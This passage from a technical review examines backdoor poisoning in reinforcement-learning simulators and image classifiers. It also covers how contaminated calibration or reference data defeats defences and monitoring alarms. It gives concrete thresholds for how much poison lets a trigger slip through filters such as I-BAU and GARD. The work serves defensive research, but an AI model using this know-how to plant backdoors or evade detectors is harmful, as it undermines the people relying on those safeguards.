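Contaminated environments also threaten people who train their own policies. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider a developer who releases a simulator that secretly plants backdoors in the agents trained in it. The simulator receives an agent's actions and returns the next state. The developer doesn't know the user's task and can't see or change the rewards, which users often compute in their own code. Earlier attacks needed access to the rewards, but this simulator only alters some of the observations and how it carries out some of the actions.

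This was enough to plant backdoors reliably. With the trigger in 1% of training steps, agents in three simulated robot tasks took the attacker's chosen action in 92.4% to 98.5% of triggered states. In four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, the attack succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time. Without the trigger, the agents performed about as well as agents trained in a clean simulator. In Breakout, they scored 466 points, compared with 477 for the cleanly trained agents.

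Rathbun and colleagues also transferred two of the policies to real robots. One robot normally waits at a crossing until another has passed, but when a plus-shaped piece of foam hung in its view, it accelerated and hit the other robot. They believe this is the first time anyone has triggered a reinforcement-learning backdoor on real robots. They report videos and recorded speeds from the robots, but no success rate.

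A user can't solve the problem by recording a calibration run in the same simulator. Rathbun and colleagues point out that defences such as the projection need clean data, which isn't available when the environment is adversarial. They recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they concede that inspection can miss tampering. The altered observations can look like domain randomisation, the random disturbances that developers add so that a policy will cope with real sensors. A malicious developer could also choose how often the trigger appears in a calibration run, so it could appear more often than the 0.3% and 1% rates used in training.

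*Plan2Cleanse* describes a defence that needs no clean data and tolerates an environment that may be poisoned. But the defender searches for triggers in a simulator, so she still has to trust whoever wrote the simulator.

### How much contamination the projection tolerates

None of these papers gives the number of triggered states needed to corrupt the safe subspace. The derivation and numerical examples below are the writer's own, not published results.

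Suppose each state x in the calibration run is a clean state s plus, with probability α, a fixed trigger τ:

x = s + bτ, where b is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise

Here α is the contamination rate. If the trigger appears independently of the state, the covariances of the two parts add. The variance of b is α(1−α), so the covariance matrix of the calibration states is

Σ + α(1−α)ττᵀ

The added term raises the variance along the trigger by α(1−α)‖τ‖² and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Let v be the variance of clean states along the trigger, and assume that τ points along one of the discarded eigenvectors. The trigger enters the safe subspace when

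v + α(1−α)‖τ‖² > λ_d

where λ_d is the variance along the weakest direction the defender should keep.

In the three-coordinate example, the variances are 4, 1 and 0.01, and the defender keeps the two directions with the highest variance. The trigger points along the third axis, so the defender keeps the trigger direction when α(1−α)‖τ‖² exceeds 0.99, the gap between the second and third variances.

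| Length of trigger | Contamination rate at which it enters |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.25% |

Doubling the trigger's length cuts the required contamination by about three quarters. A trigger shorter than about 2 never enters, because α(1−α) is at most one quarter. These figures assume that the defender subtracts the average state first. Bharti and colleagues' uncentred formula adds αττᵀ instead, which lowers the threshold from 4.13% to 3.96% for a trigger of length 5.

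The next table shows the filter's output for the clean state (2, −1, 0.1) and for the same state with the trigger of length 5. The filter subtracts the average calibration state, projects the result, and adds the average back.

| Contamination | Variance on third axis | Axes kept | Clean state becomes | Triggered state becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 1 and 2 | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
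| 3% | 0.74 | 1 and 2 | (2, −1, 0.15) | (2, −1, 0.15) |
| 5% | 1.20 | 1 and 3 | (2, 0, 0.1) | (2, 0, 5.1) |

At 3% contamination, the filter still removes the trigger. The only change is a constant 0.15 on the third axis, because the average calibration state now includes 3% of the trigger. At 5%, the filter lets the whole trigger through to the policy and erases the second coordinate even when no trigger is present. A car with this filter would drive worse on ordinary roads and have no protection against the sticker.

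Smoother policies are more prone to this failure. The smaller the Lipschitz constant L, the longer a trigger must be to reverse an action, and longer triggers enter the safe subspace at lower contamination rates.

The derivation fails if the trigger appears more often in some states than in others. The covariance matrix then gains terms that link the trigger to those states, and the safe subspace tilts towards the trigger even below the threshold. Suppose the second coordinate follows a bell curve and the trigger of length 5 appears only in the 1% of states where that coordinate is highest. The subspace would tilt by about 10° and let through roughly 0.9 of the trigger's 5 units.

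The rule for choosing the number of directions can matter even more. Suppose the defender uses Bharti and colleagues' eigenvalue threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, and one of 40 Boxing states contains the trigger, a value of 255 in the unused byte. The average square of that byte would be 255²/40, or about 1,600, which is far above the threshold, so the filter would keep a 25th direction and let the whole trigger through. It would still keep every real direction, so the agent would play normally in a clean test and the defender would have no warning. A single triggered state can defeat the filter because Boxing states vary so little, which is also why so few clean states are enough in that game.

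### Why more data does not help

A larger calibration run gives a more accurate estimate of the covariance of all the recorded states, including any triggered ones. If 5% of the states are triggered, the estimate approaches the contaminated matrix, in which the trigger's direction has more variance than the second axis. More data can therefore make failure more likely. At this contamination rate, a run of 10 states has a 60% chance of containing no triggers, but in a run of 10,000 the triggered share will almost certainly exceed the 4.1% threshold.

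Below the threshold, extra data does help, but the defender needs more of it. At 3% contamination with the trigger of length 5, the eigengap shrinks from 0.99 to 0.26. The number of states that Bharti and colleagues' theorem requires grows with the inverse square of the eigengap, so this change alone multiplies it by about 14.

The proof fails where it bounds the estimation error, because the covariance inequality used there requires independent samples of clean driving, which a contaminated run doesn't supply. Once the trigger has replaced a real direction, the difference between the true projection P and the estimated projection P̂ stays at 1 however many states the defender collects. The error bound is BL/(1−γ)² times this difference. In the three-coordinate example, that is about 219, far above the maximum of 10 that any policy can earn.

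The proof would still fail if we defined the safe subspace from the contaminated distribution. The estimate would then converge to the right target, but the proof needs projection to remove the trigger (Pf = 0), and the trigger would now lie inside the subspace.

### The alarm can fail before the filter

Uddin and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the removed lengths in the calibration run. If more than 1% of the calibration states contain a trigger, and these have the longest removed parts, the threshold falls among the lengths removed from triggered states. At 3% contamination, only about a third of triggered observations would exceed it. In the three-coordinate example, the projection would still remove the trigger of length 5 at this level of contamination, but the defender would receive far fewer warnings of an attack.

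A defence that monitors actions has a similar weakness. If triggered steps contaminated Yu and colleagues' baseline runs, they would shift the average action probabilities and inflate the standard deviations. If a share α of the recorded steps have the same abnormal probability for some action, that probability can't lie more than √((1−α)/α) standard deviations from the average, however extreme the behaviour is. With 5% contamination, the limit is 4.4 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues' warning about recalibration doesn't cover poisoned logs.

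### ORAN-DEFEND with a contaminated calibration run

Uddin and colleagues tested contamination directly in their mobile-network system. They assumed the defender estimates the safe subspace from unlabelled network data, 10% of which is poisoned (about 205 of their usual 2,048 states). They again kept 20 of the 160 directions and compared the result with a clean calibration run. The table shows how much of the lost return the filter recovered when the attacker could use the full, unrestricted trigger.

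| Attack | Clean calibration | 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| SleeperNets | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| TrojDRL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Q-Incept | 0.0% | 33.0% |

Only BadRL tests whether contamination destroys protection, because even the clean filter gave little or no protection against the other three attacks. Uddin and colleagues explain that the contaminated subspace came to include the poison's direction, which is the mechanism in the derivation.

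They don't state the trigger's length, but we can roughly estimate the length required from their other figures. If we again read "energy" as summed variance, the 42.5 remaining after the top 4 directions means the 20th direction has a variance of at most 2.7. At 10% contamination, a fixed trigger of length 5.5, less than half the length of a typical clean state, would then be enough to enter the subspace.

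The rise for Q-Incept is harder to explain, and Uddin and colleagues don't offer an explanation. The contaminated filter may have erased a direction that the policy used to recognise the trigger. It may also have pushed the policy towards the nominal action, which would count as recovery because that action seems to be correct in every state of this test. The difference could also be noise. The paper gives no error bars, and its two clean-filter figures for SleeperNets already differ by about 15 points. Chance variation of that size could explain a good part of the 33-point rise, but is unlikely to explain the fall from 99.9% to zero.

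Uddin and colleagues also repeated the test with triggers confined to the discarded directions. The filter recovered 100% of the lost return for all four attacks, with or without contamination, and they conclude that such triggers remain removable under mild contamination. The derivation implies that a long enough trigger would not be removable, and their BadRL result also makes the conclusion doubtful. The unrestricted BadRL trigger already has 98.5% of its length in the discarded directions, so confining it there turns it by only about 10°. Yet the contaminated filter recovered all of the lost return against the confined trigger and none against the unrestricted one.

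The two tests used separately trained policies, which may account for some of this. The researchers may also have recalculated the confined trigger to be perpendicular to the contaminated subspace, in which case the filter would remove it whatever the calibration run contained. The researchers don't report which subspace they used, or whether the poisoned states in this test contained the confined trigger or the full one.

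Uddin and colleagues also report a puzzlingly large angle between the clean and contaminated subspaces. It averages about 79° over the 20 principal angles, which measure how far apart two subspaces lie, whereas two unrelated subspaces of this size would average roughly 70°. A single fixed trigger that replaced one direction would leave the other 19 in place, for an average of 4.5°. Their triggers change with the state and can disturb more directions, but it is still surprising that data which is 90% clean would produce a subspace so different from the clean one. If the figure is right, the filter was discarding most of the network's normal variation, and full recovery was possible only because the task required so little information.

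This one preprint shows that contamination can remove the protection that a clean calibration run provides. It doesn't show how much contamination is too much, because Uddin and colleagues tried only one rate on one dataset. A better test would raise the contamination rate from zero while keeping the policy and trigger fixed, then repeat this for several trigger lengths. If the derivation is right, recovery should collapse at a lower contamination rate for longer triggers.

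### Evidence from related work

No other published experiment in reinforcement learning appears to put triggers into a calibration run that the defender believes is clean. Rathbun and colleagues cite their earlier work as showing that evasive triggers easily break the projection, but that concerns the design of the trigger, not the data used to build the filter. Chen and colleagues' state predictor might learn to predict triggers if its training data contained them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

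Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by expecting triggers in the recorded episodes. Their method finds the time steps that best explain why the agent failed, then the features of the state that drove its actions at those steps. It treats these features as the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore them. The defender doesn't need to know which episodes are clean, but the trigger has to appear and do visible damage, so the method would be of little use on a contaminated log of otherwise good driving. Yuan and colleagues also assume a single backdoor and, for triggers added to observations, a fixed shape and position.

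The closest evidence comes from anomaly detection, where engineers have long used principal component analysis (PCA) to describe normal data with the same kind of subspace. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) describes PCA's sensitivity to outliers as well known. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Rubinstein and colleagues showed that poisoning can shift what a PCA detector treats as normal. Even in industrial control, though, studies of poisoned training data have mostly been about detectors that keep updating while in use. A calibration run recorded once, before deployment, is closer to the offline case, which has been studied less.

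The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a theoretical result by Kloft and Laskov that also involves a threshold. Their detector measures how far a data point lies from the centre of the normal samples and updates that centre as new data arrives. An attacker who controls more than a certain share of the data can move the centre towards the points she wants accepted. Below that share, the attack fails however long she tries. The ordinary covariance estimate has no such safe share, because the contamination rate it can tolerate falls towards zero as the trigger gets longer. Robust versions of PCA aim to limit the influence of contaminated data.

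## How much poison in the clean set can classifier defences tolerate?

Published tests suggest that many classifier defences tolerate very little poison. In the broadest test, Zeng and colleagues contaminated the clean sets of five defences. For one, a repair method Zeng had helped develop, 8 poisoned images among 1,000 undid most of the repair.

### Five defences with contaminated references

The five defences use the reference in different ways:

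- The frequency detector looks for poisoned images in a training set. It is a small network that reads an image's frequency spectrum, where artificial patterns tend to leave traces that ordinary photographs lack. The defender trains it to distinguish reference images from copies with made-up patterns added.
- MNTD is Xu and colleagues' detector of backdoored models. Here the defender trains its example models, 256 clean and 256 with planted backdoors, on the reference.
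- Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses the reference twice, to reconstruct the trigger and then to retrain the model to ignore it.
- I-BAU searches for a single disturbance that makes the model misclassify reference images, retrains the model to classify them correctly despite it, and repeats the two steps.
- MW-Net deals with wrong labels instead of backdoors. While a classifier trains on badly labelled data, a second small network decides how much each example counts. The defender tunes this second network so that the classifier does well on the reference.

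For the first four, Zeng and colleagues used BadNets backdoors, whose trigger is a fixed patch. For MW-Net, they gave 20% of the training images a random wrong label and contaminated the reference set with mislabelled images.

| Defence | Reference | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Pure reference | Contaminated reference | Bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | poisoned images found | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 |
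| MNTD | 1,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 road signs (GTSRB) | attack success rate | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 |
| I-BAU | 1,000 road signs (GTSRB) | attack success rate | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 |
| MW-Net | 100 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 |

The paper's abstract describes a dramatic loss of performance with less than 1% poison, but only I-BAU's contamination rate was that low. The rate was 1% for the two detectors, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net.

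### Detectors learn the trigger as normal

The frequency detector treats every image in its reference set as clean. If one of those images carries the trigger patch, the network trains on an example that labels the trigger's spectrum clean. The other poisoned images carry the same patch, so the network probably classifies them as clean too. With only 100 reference images, a single example can influence the network a lot.

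The 3.11% score is the share of poisoned images that the contaminated detector found. A coin flip would find 50% of them, but it would also discard half of the clean images. The detector may flag very few images overall, so it is not necessarily worse than guessing.

With MNTD, the harm probably starts when the defender trains the example models. All 512 learn from the same reference set, so ten poisoned digits can plant the real backdoor in the supposedly clean models as well. Traces of that backdoor then no longer distinguish these models from the ones the defender backdoored on purpose.

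### Retraining teaches the backdoor again

A poisoned road sign image in the reference set carries both the trigger and the attacker's label. Retraining on it strengthens the link between trigger and label that the defender wants to break.

Contamination probably does little harm to Neural Cleanse before this stage. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives pseudocode for the trigger search. In that search, an image that already carries the real trigger adds almost nothing, and the other 97% of the images still guide the search.

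If Zeng and colleagues followed the original retraining recipe, about 200 of the 1,000 images carried the reconstructed trigger with correct labels, while 30 carried the real trigger with a wrong label. Those 30 still brought the attack success rate back to 62.67%. The reconstruction may only resemble the real trigger, in which case each correct example weakens the backdoor less than each poisoned one strengthens it.

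Zeng and colleagues say that I-BAU is more fragile because it adds its simulated trigger to fewer reference images. Retraining then includes fewer examples that teach the model to ignore the trigger, so fewer poisoned images are needed to outweigh them. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of images with the simulated trigger.

Other experiments suggest that poisoned images mostly revive a backdoor that the repair has left partly intact. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took models that I-BAU and four other methods had repaired and retrained them for five passes on 1,000 images. The number of poisoned images among these was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% of its training data poisoned. The backdoor quickly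 returned in all the repaired models, with an average recovery of about 82% for one method and 85% for another. The same retraining did not create a backdoor in models that had never had one.

How quickly a backdoor returns depends on the repair. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), an attacker retrained repaired models on data with a contamination rate of 0.1%. After three passes over this data, the attack success rate was 2.3% for super-fine-tuning, the paper's own method, and 76.3% for ABL, another defence. Min and colleagues attribute such differences to how far a repair moves the network's weights from those of the backdoored model. Both studies introduced the poison after the repair, so they support the idea that poisoned data can restore a backdoor but don't measure how much poison a defence can tolerate in its reference set.

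For retraining, the label on a triggered image matters more than the trigger. Min and colleagues also repaired models with images that carried the real trigger and their correct labels. The attack success rate stayed low even after later retraining on poisoned images. A triggered image with a corrected label is therefore more useful to a defender than another clean image.

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from a model that generates text about images. Its defence replaces the attacker's outputs with harmless ones before retraining. The attack success rate stayed below 3% whether 10% or 50% of the data was poisoned, possibly because more poison also provided more triggered examples with harmless outputs.

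Correcting labels does not help against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The labels are already correct, and retraining on these images still links the trigger to the target class. Correcting labels also does not help the frequency detector, which would accept the trigger as normal whatever the image's label.

### Why MW-Net copes better

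MW-Net lost about 9 points of accuracy when a fifth of its reference data was mislabelled, which made that data as badly labelled as the training data. It still raised accuracy from 69.99% to 81.84%, more than half of the improvement it achieved with a pure reference set.

Random labelling errors partly cancel out because they differ from image to image. One picture of a dog may be labelled "ship" and another "frog", and the correct labels still form the largest group. Poisoned images all link the same pattern to the same label, so their effects don't cancel out in this way. The MW-Net result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would cope with a backdoor in its reference set.

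### How firm the numbers are

Zeng and colleagues tested each defence in the five-way comparison at only one contamination rate, so the results don't show the rate at which any of them starts to fail. Neural Cleanse might fail with 5 poisoned images or keep working with nearly 30. All the reference sets contained small images, and the first four defences faced the same simple kind of trigger.

A retest of those four defences with references drawn at random from poisoned data partly addressed the last limitation. The five triggers included a watermark, a square and two patterns designed to be hard to see. MNTD was tested against BadNets and against a trigger blended faintly into the image.

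| Defence | Triggers | Measure | Pure reference | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 5 | poisoned images found | 89–100% | 0.2–53% |
| MNTD | 2 | AUC | 99–100% | 47–50% |
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | attack success rate | 16–19% | 59–71% |
| I-BAU | 5 | attack success rate | 5–19% | 93–99% |

The failures therefore occur with more than one trigger. This test also compares I-BAU and Neural Cleanse more fairly, because both used reference sets drawn in the same way. I-BAU gave almost no protection, while Neural Cleanse still stopped about a third of the attacks.

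However, the frequency detector's results are erratic. The data was 5% poisoned, so a random reference of 100 images would contain about five poisoned ones. With such a reference, the detector found 44.88% of the BadNets images, compared with 3.11% when the reference contained only one poisoned image. Even with a pure reference, its score was 89.27% in one test and 99.95% in the other. More poison is unlikely to have helped, so the outcome probably depends a good deal on which images are in such a small set.

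### Tests that vary the amount of poison

Few studies have followed this up, and most new defences still assume a clean reference. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes about ten clean images per class, so one poisoned image would contaminate about a tenth of a class's reference data. *SAGE* (2026) relies on independently verified examples. When Wei and colleagues built a reference set from poisoned training data to compare repair methods, they knew which images they had poisoned and removed them all.

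The most detailed test is in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which repairs CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 20,000 ImageNet pictures, 20 for each of 1,000 classes. For each picture, the method finds a faint disturbance of the whole image and a small patch that change the model's internal representation as much as possible. It then trains the model to represent the altered pictures as it represents the original.

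With a pure reference, this cut the attack success rate below 1% for six attacks on two versions of CLIP. For one attack, the researchers then added poisoned pictures with the attacker's label to the reference:

| Poisoned pictures added | Share of the reference | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 5% | 19.03% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9% | 68.68% |
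| 5 | 0.025% | 20% | 83.08% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 33% | 87.28% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 50% | 98.80% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 83% | 99.95% |

Two poisoned pictures in 20,000 undid most of the repair. The model's accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so the defender would not have noticed the problem from an ordinary accuracy test.

GARD looks far more fragile than I-BAU when contamination is measured as a share of the whole reference set, because the attack on I-BAU needed 0.8% contamination to reach a similar success rate. The share of the target class may be a better measure, because all the poisoned images carry that class's label. If the 1,000 road signs were spread evenly over the dataset's 43 classes, the target class would have had about 23 images, 8 poisoned images would make up about a third of it, and the two defences would look much more alike.

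Wang, Cai and colleagues argue that carefully verifying the reference set is practical because it has only 20,000 pictures, while some rival methods use 500,000 image–caption pairs. But it is still hard to check 20,000 pictures without missing two poisoned ones. Skipping the check would not work, because the attacker in this test poisoned 0.3% of the model's training data, and a random draw of 20,000 examples from that data would include about 60 poisoned ones.

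Leaving the target class out of the clean set also works. Without its 20 pictures, the attack success rate fell to 0.03% and accuracy dropped by only one point. That would remove all the poison in this test, but the defender would have to know which class the attacker had chosen.

The detector Beatrix tolerates much more. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports that it still works when 5 of the 30 reference images per class are poisoned, a contamination rate of about 16%. The paper's main tests use triggers that differ from image to image, which are harder to detect than a fixed patch.

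Beatrix measures how strongly pairs of features inside the network occur together in each reference image. For each measurement, it takes the median across these images and the MAD, the median distance from that median. It treats values within 10 MADs of the median as normal, then adds up how far an image's values fall outside their normal ranges.

A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose one measurement has a median of 0 and a MAD of 1 in clean images, but equals 100 in triggered images. If 5 of 30 images are triggered, the mean is about 17 and the standard deviation about 37, so a triggered image is only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean and looks fairly ordinary. If the clean values follow a bell curve, the median rises only to about 0.4 and the MAD to about 1.3, so the normal range ends near 13, far below 100.

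This protection weakens as contamination grows. At 30% contamination, the normal range in the example would extend to about 19, which would hide a milder trigger that gives 15. Once more than half of the images are poisoned, the median can be a triggered image's value.

A detector that tolerates a contaminated reference set can still miss newer attacks. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack that Beatrix misses. Beatrix flags a class when its anomaly score reaches about 7.4, but the target class scored only 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Beatrix relies on the poisoned images in a class forming a separate group, but on CIFAR-10 they largely overlapped with the clean ones.

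## Can clean data be picked out of a contaminated pool?

A defender with no trusted source of images has to pick clean reference data out of the training set, which an attacker may have partly poisoned. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, five automated filters and 48 professional data labellers all let too many poisoned images through. Their own filter, Meta-Sift, let none through as long as clean images were in the majority. Good results have also been reported for newer methods, but each assumes that poisoned images differ from clean ones in a particular way, and some attacks already break these assumptions.

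### Why precision matters more than coverage

Suppose a pool has 50,000 images, 2,500 of them poisoned. A defender who needs a reference set of 1,000 can discard more than 46,000 clean images without harm. But the 1,000 she keeps must contain almost no poison, since 8 poisoned images were enough to undo most of I-BAU's repair.

Ordinary outlier detection instead aims to find as many bad items as possible. A detector that found 95% of the poisoned images and discarded no clean images would leave 125 poisoned images among 47,500 clean ones. A reference set of 20,000 images drawn at random from the remainder would contain about 50 poisoned ones, and two were enough to undo most of GARD's repair. A filter that identified only 1,000 clean images but never accepted a poisoned one would be more useful.

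### Filters that do worse than chance

Zeng and colleagues tested five filters on CIFAR-10. Each filter gives every image a suspicion score, and the defender keeps the 100 least suspicious images in each of the ten classes.

- Class mean suspects images whose pixels are far from the average image of their class.
- Reconstructed mean does the same, but replaces the average with a typical image reconstructed from a model trained on the whole pool.
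- Spectral filtering finds the direction in which the model's internal features vary most, and suspects images that lie far along it.
- Loss scan suspects images that the model learns unusually fast in its first five passes over the data.
- Self-influence suspects images that have little influence on the model's training loss.

The table shows how many of the 100 images kept for the attacker's target class, dogs, were clean. In the first attack, the attacker labels cats as dogs. Narcissus and Poison Frogs alter pictures of dogs without changing their labels, while BadNets adds a patch and changes the label.

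| Filter | Cats labelled as dogs | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Class mean | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Reconstructed mean | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Spectral filtering | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Loss scan | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
| Self-influence | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

The filters did worse than random choice in ten of the 20 results, and each filter did so at least once. Even the best result against BadNets leaves 24 poisoned images in the reference set of 1,000, three times the number that defeated I-BAU.

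In the Narcissus test, the reconstructed mean kept only poisoned dog images. Presumably the model had learned the trigger as a typical feature of dogs, so the reconstructed dog contained it too. The loss scan failed in a similar way when the attacker gave a fifth of all images random wrong labels. It selects images that models learn slowly, on the assumption that they are clean. Models also learn mislabelled images slowly, and about 90% of the images the scan kept were mislabelled.

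Across a wider set of twelve attacks, 25 of 60 results were worse than random selection, and only one selection was completely clean. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, because it would mean that 147% of a selection was poisoned, but correcting it would hardly change the overall result.

### What human inspectors miss

Zeng and colleagues also recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each poisoned at a rate of 10% by a different attack, and gave each dataset to three inspectors. Each inspector saw every image in a single dataset, along with its label, and had to decide whether the image was clean.

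| What the attacker changed | Datasets | Poison missed | Poison left among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

The last column is calculated from the miss rates and the false-alarm rate, which was 9.13% of the clean images. The inspectors could see that a cat labelled "dog" was wrong. But when the attacker slightly altered a picture of a dog and left its label alone, they did little better than rejecting a tenth of the images at random, which would miss 90% of the poison.

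The figure for changed labels comes from only three people, who together missed 25 of 300 poisoned images. CIFAR-10 pictures are also 32 pixels wide. Inspectors might spot a patch more easily on a larger picture, though the larger size would help less with changes designed to be faint.

Since coverage matters so little, a defender could discard every image that any of the three inspectors rejected. She would lose a quarter of the clean images, which she can spare. If the inspectors' mistakes were independent, only about 0.1% of the poison with changed labels and images would get past all three, but about 64% of the image-only poison would. Inspectors probably tend to miss the same images, so more of both kinds would get through than these figures suggest.

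### How many images an audit needs

A defender can inspect a random sample to estimate how contaminated the pool is, instead of cleaning it. If a share p of the pool is poisoned, n random images are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299. So if the defender inspects 299 random images without missing any poison, and finds none, she can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the pool is poisoned.

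If inspectors miss a share m of the poison, each image reveals poison with probability p(1 − m) instead of p, and she needs a larger sample:

| Poison missed | Images needed to show contamination is below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 2,995 |
| 10.8% | 335 | about 3,360 |
| 86% | about 2,140 | about 21,400 |

These calculations assume that the inspectors reject no clean images. At the study's false-alarm rate, they would reject about 27 out of 299 clean images, and someone would have to recheck each one reliably. Without a second check, the defender could only look for an unusually high rejection rate. If 1% of the pool had image-only poison, the rate would rise from 9.13% to about 9.18%, and the defender would need nearly a million images to have even a 50% chance of noticing the increase.

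A bound of 1% is also weak. I-BAU failed at contamination rates below 1%, and if all the poisoned images carry one label in a ten-class pool, 1% of the pool is about a tenth of that class. If the inspectors were perfect, the defender would also have little need for the audit, because the 299 checked images could serve as the clean reference, and some defences use only 100.

For a calibration run, the defender would have to sample whole episodes, since neighbouring frames are likely to show the same sticker.

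### How Meta-Sift works

A model trained only on clean images does badly on poisoned ones, because it has never learned the trigger and many of their labels are wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore look for a way to split the pool so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, and take the clean reference data from the part used for training.

Nobody could try every split of 50,000 images. Meta-Sift therefore gives each image i a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly it belongs in the training part:

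choose the weights to maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) · Lᵢ(θ*), where θ* minimises Σ vᵢ · Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Lᵢ is its loss, or error, on image i. The second expression trains the model on the images with high weights, and the first measures how badly it does on the rest. The algorithm finds an approximate solution as follows:

1. Train a classifier for one pass over the whole pool, with every weight set to 1.
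2. Go through the pool once more in small batches. For each batch, make a trial update of the classifier and work out how different weights would change its loss on the low-weight images. Adjust the weights to increase that loss, then update the classifier for real.
3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds to obtain five trained pairs of classifier and weighting rule, which the researchers call sifters.
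4. Make a copy of the pool for each sifter, with every image randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. Let each sifter weight its own copy, then average the weights.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

In the second step, the defender trains only a small network of about 100 nodes, which takes an image's loss and returns its weight, rather than adjusting 50,000 weights separately. The whole procedure took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10. Three of the older filters first need a fully trained model, and training it took 5,411 seconds.

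Meta-Sift's objective alone doesn't determine which part is clean, since a model trained on the poisoned images would also do badly on the clean ones. Meta-Sift favours the majority by starting with every image in the training part and stopping after one pass, so it assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned.

### What Meta-Sift achieved

When this assumption held, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in every test, and none were poisoned. The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, at poison rates of up to 40%, and most of the same attacks on road signs, faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. But when half of each affected class was poisoned, 12% to 32% of the images it selected from those classes were poisoned, depending on the attack.

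The sifted images also worked as a reference. With them, I-BAU cut the success rate of a BadNets attack on road signs to 10.65%, compared with 12.58% with images known to be clean. Neural Cleanse cut it to 16.42% with the sifted images and 18.83% with the known clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the sifted images do slightly better because they are more typical of their class, but couldn't confirm this by looking at the images.

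The random alterations in step 4 greatly increase the number of clean images that can be selected. In a separate test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, five sifters could select 5,170 images before any poison appeared, and one sifter could select 1,550. Without the alterations, the limit was 280. On road signs, about 4,000 selected images stayed clean when the attacker had swapped labels, but against Narcissus, precision began to fall at around 2,000. These amounts are plenty for most reference sets but far too small to train a good model from scratch.

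A perfect score does not rule out a low rate of contamination. In an attack with one target class, only 100 of the images selected in each run come from the class that contains the poison. Three runs give at most 300 such images. By the audit arithmetic, that rules out a contamination rate of 1% in that class, but not 0.5%.

### Trusting another model instead

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, rely on CLIP, a public image–caption model. They assume that CLIP roughly recognises what is in a picture and that the attacker hasn't tampered with the model.

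CLIP estimates the probability p that an image's label is right, and the image's score is −log p, which is high when the label doesn't fit. This can reveal changed labels, but not clean-label attacks. For those, the researchers compute the same score with the suspect model after five passes of training. Here a very low score is suspicious, because a trigger makes the label unusually easy to learn. They accept an image as clean if neither score puts it in the most suspicious fifth, which keeps around 70% of the pool.

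They then gave these images to four older defences that need clean data, and compared the results with those from a genuinely clean set 5% the size of the training data. The table shows the attack success rate that remained after each defence. "Fixed" triggers are the same in every image, and "varying" ones mostly differ from image to image.

| Defence | Fixed, clean set | Fixed, sifted set | Varying, clean set | Varying, sifted set |
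|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 21.7% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| MCR | 51.1% | 1.4% | 47.9% | 24.3% |
| I-BAU | 16.5% | 25.7% | 30.3% | 6.2% |
| ANP | 21.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight results improved, but the sifted sets were about 14 times larger than the clean ones, and Xu, Yang and colleagues think this explains much of the improvement. So the comparison doesn't show that the sifted images were free of poison. The one result that got worse was for I-BAU, which is very sensitive to contamination, though other differences could explain the worse result.

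The full method also retrains the suspect model to unlearn the most suspicious images. It cut the average attack success rate across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 0.2%.

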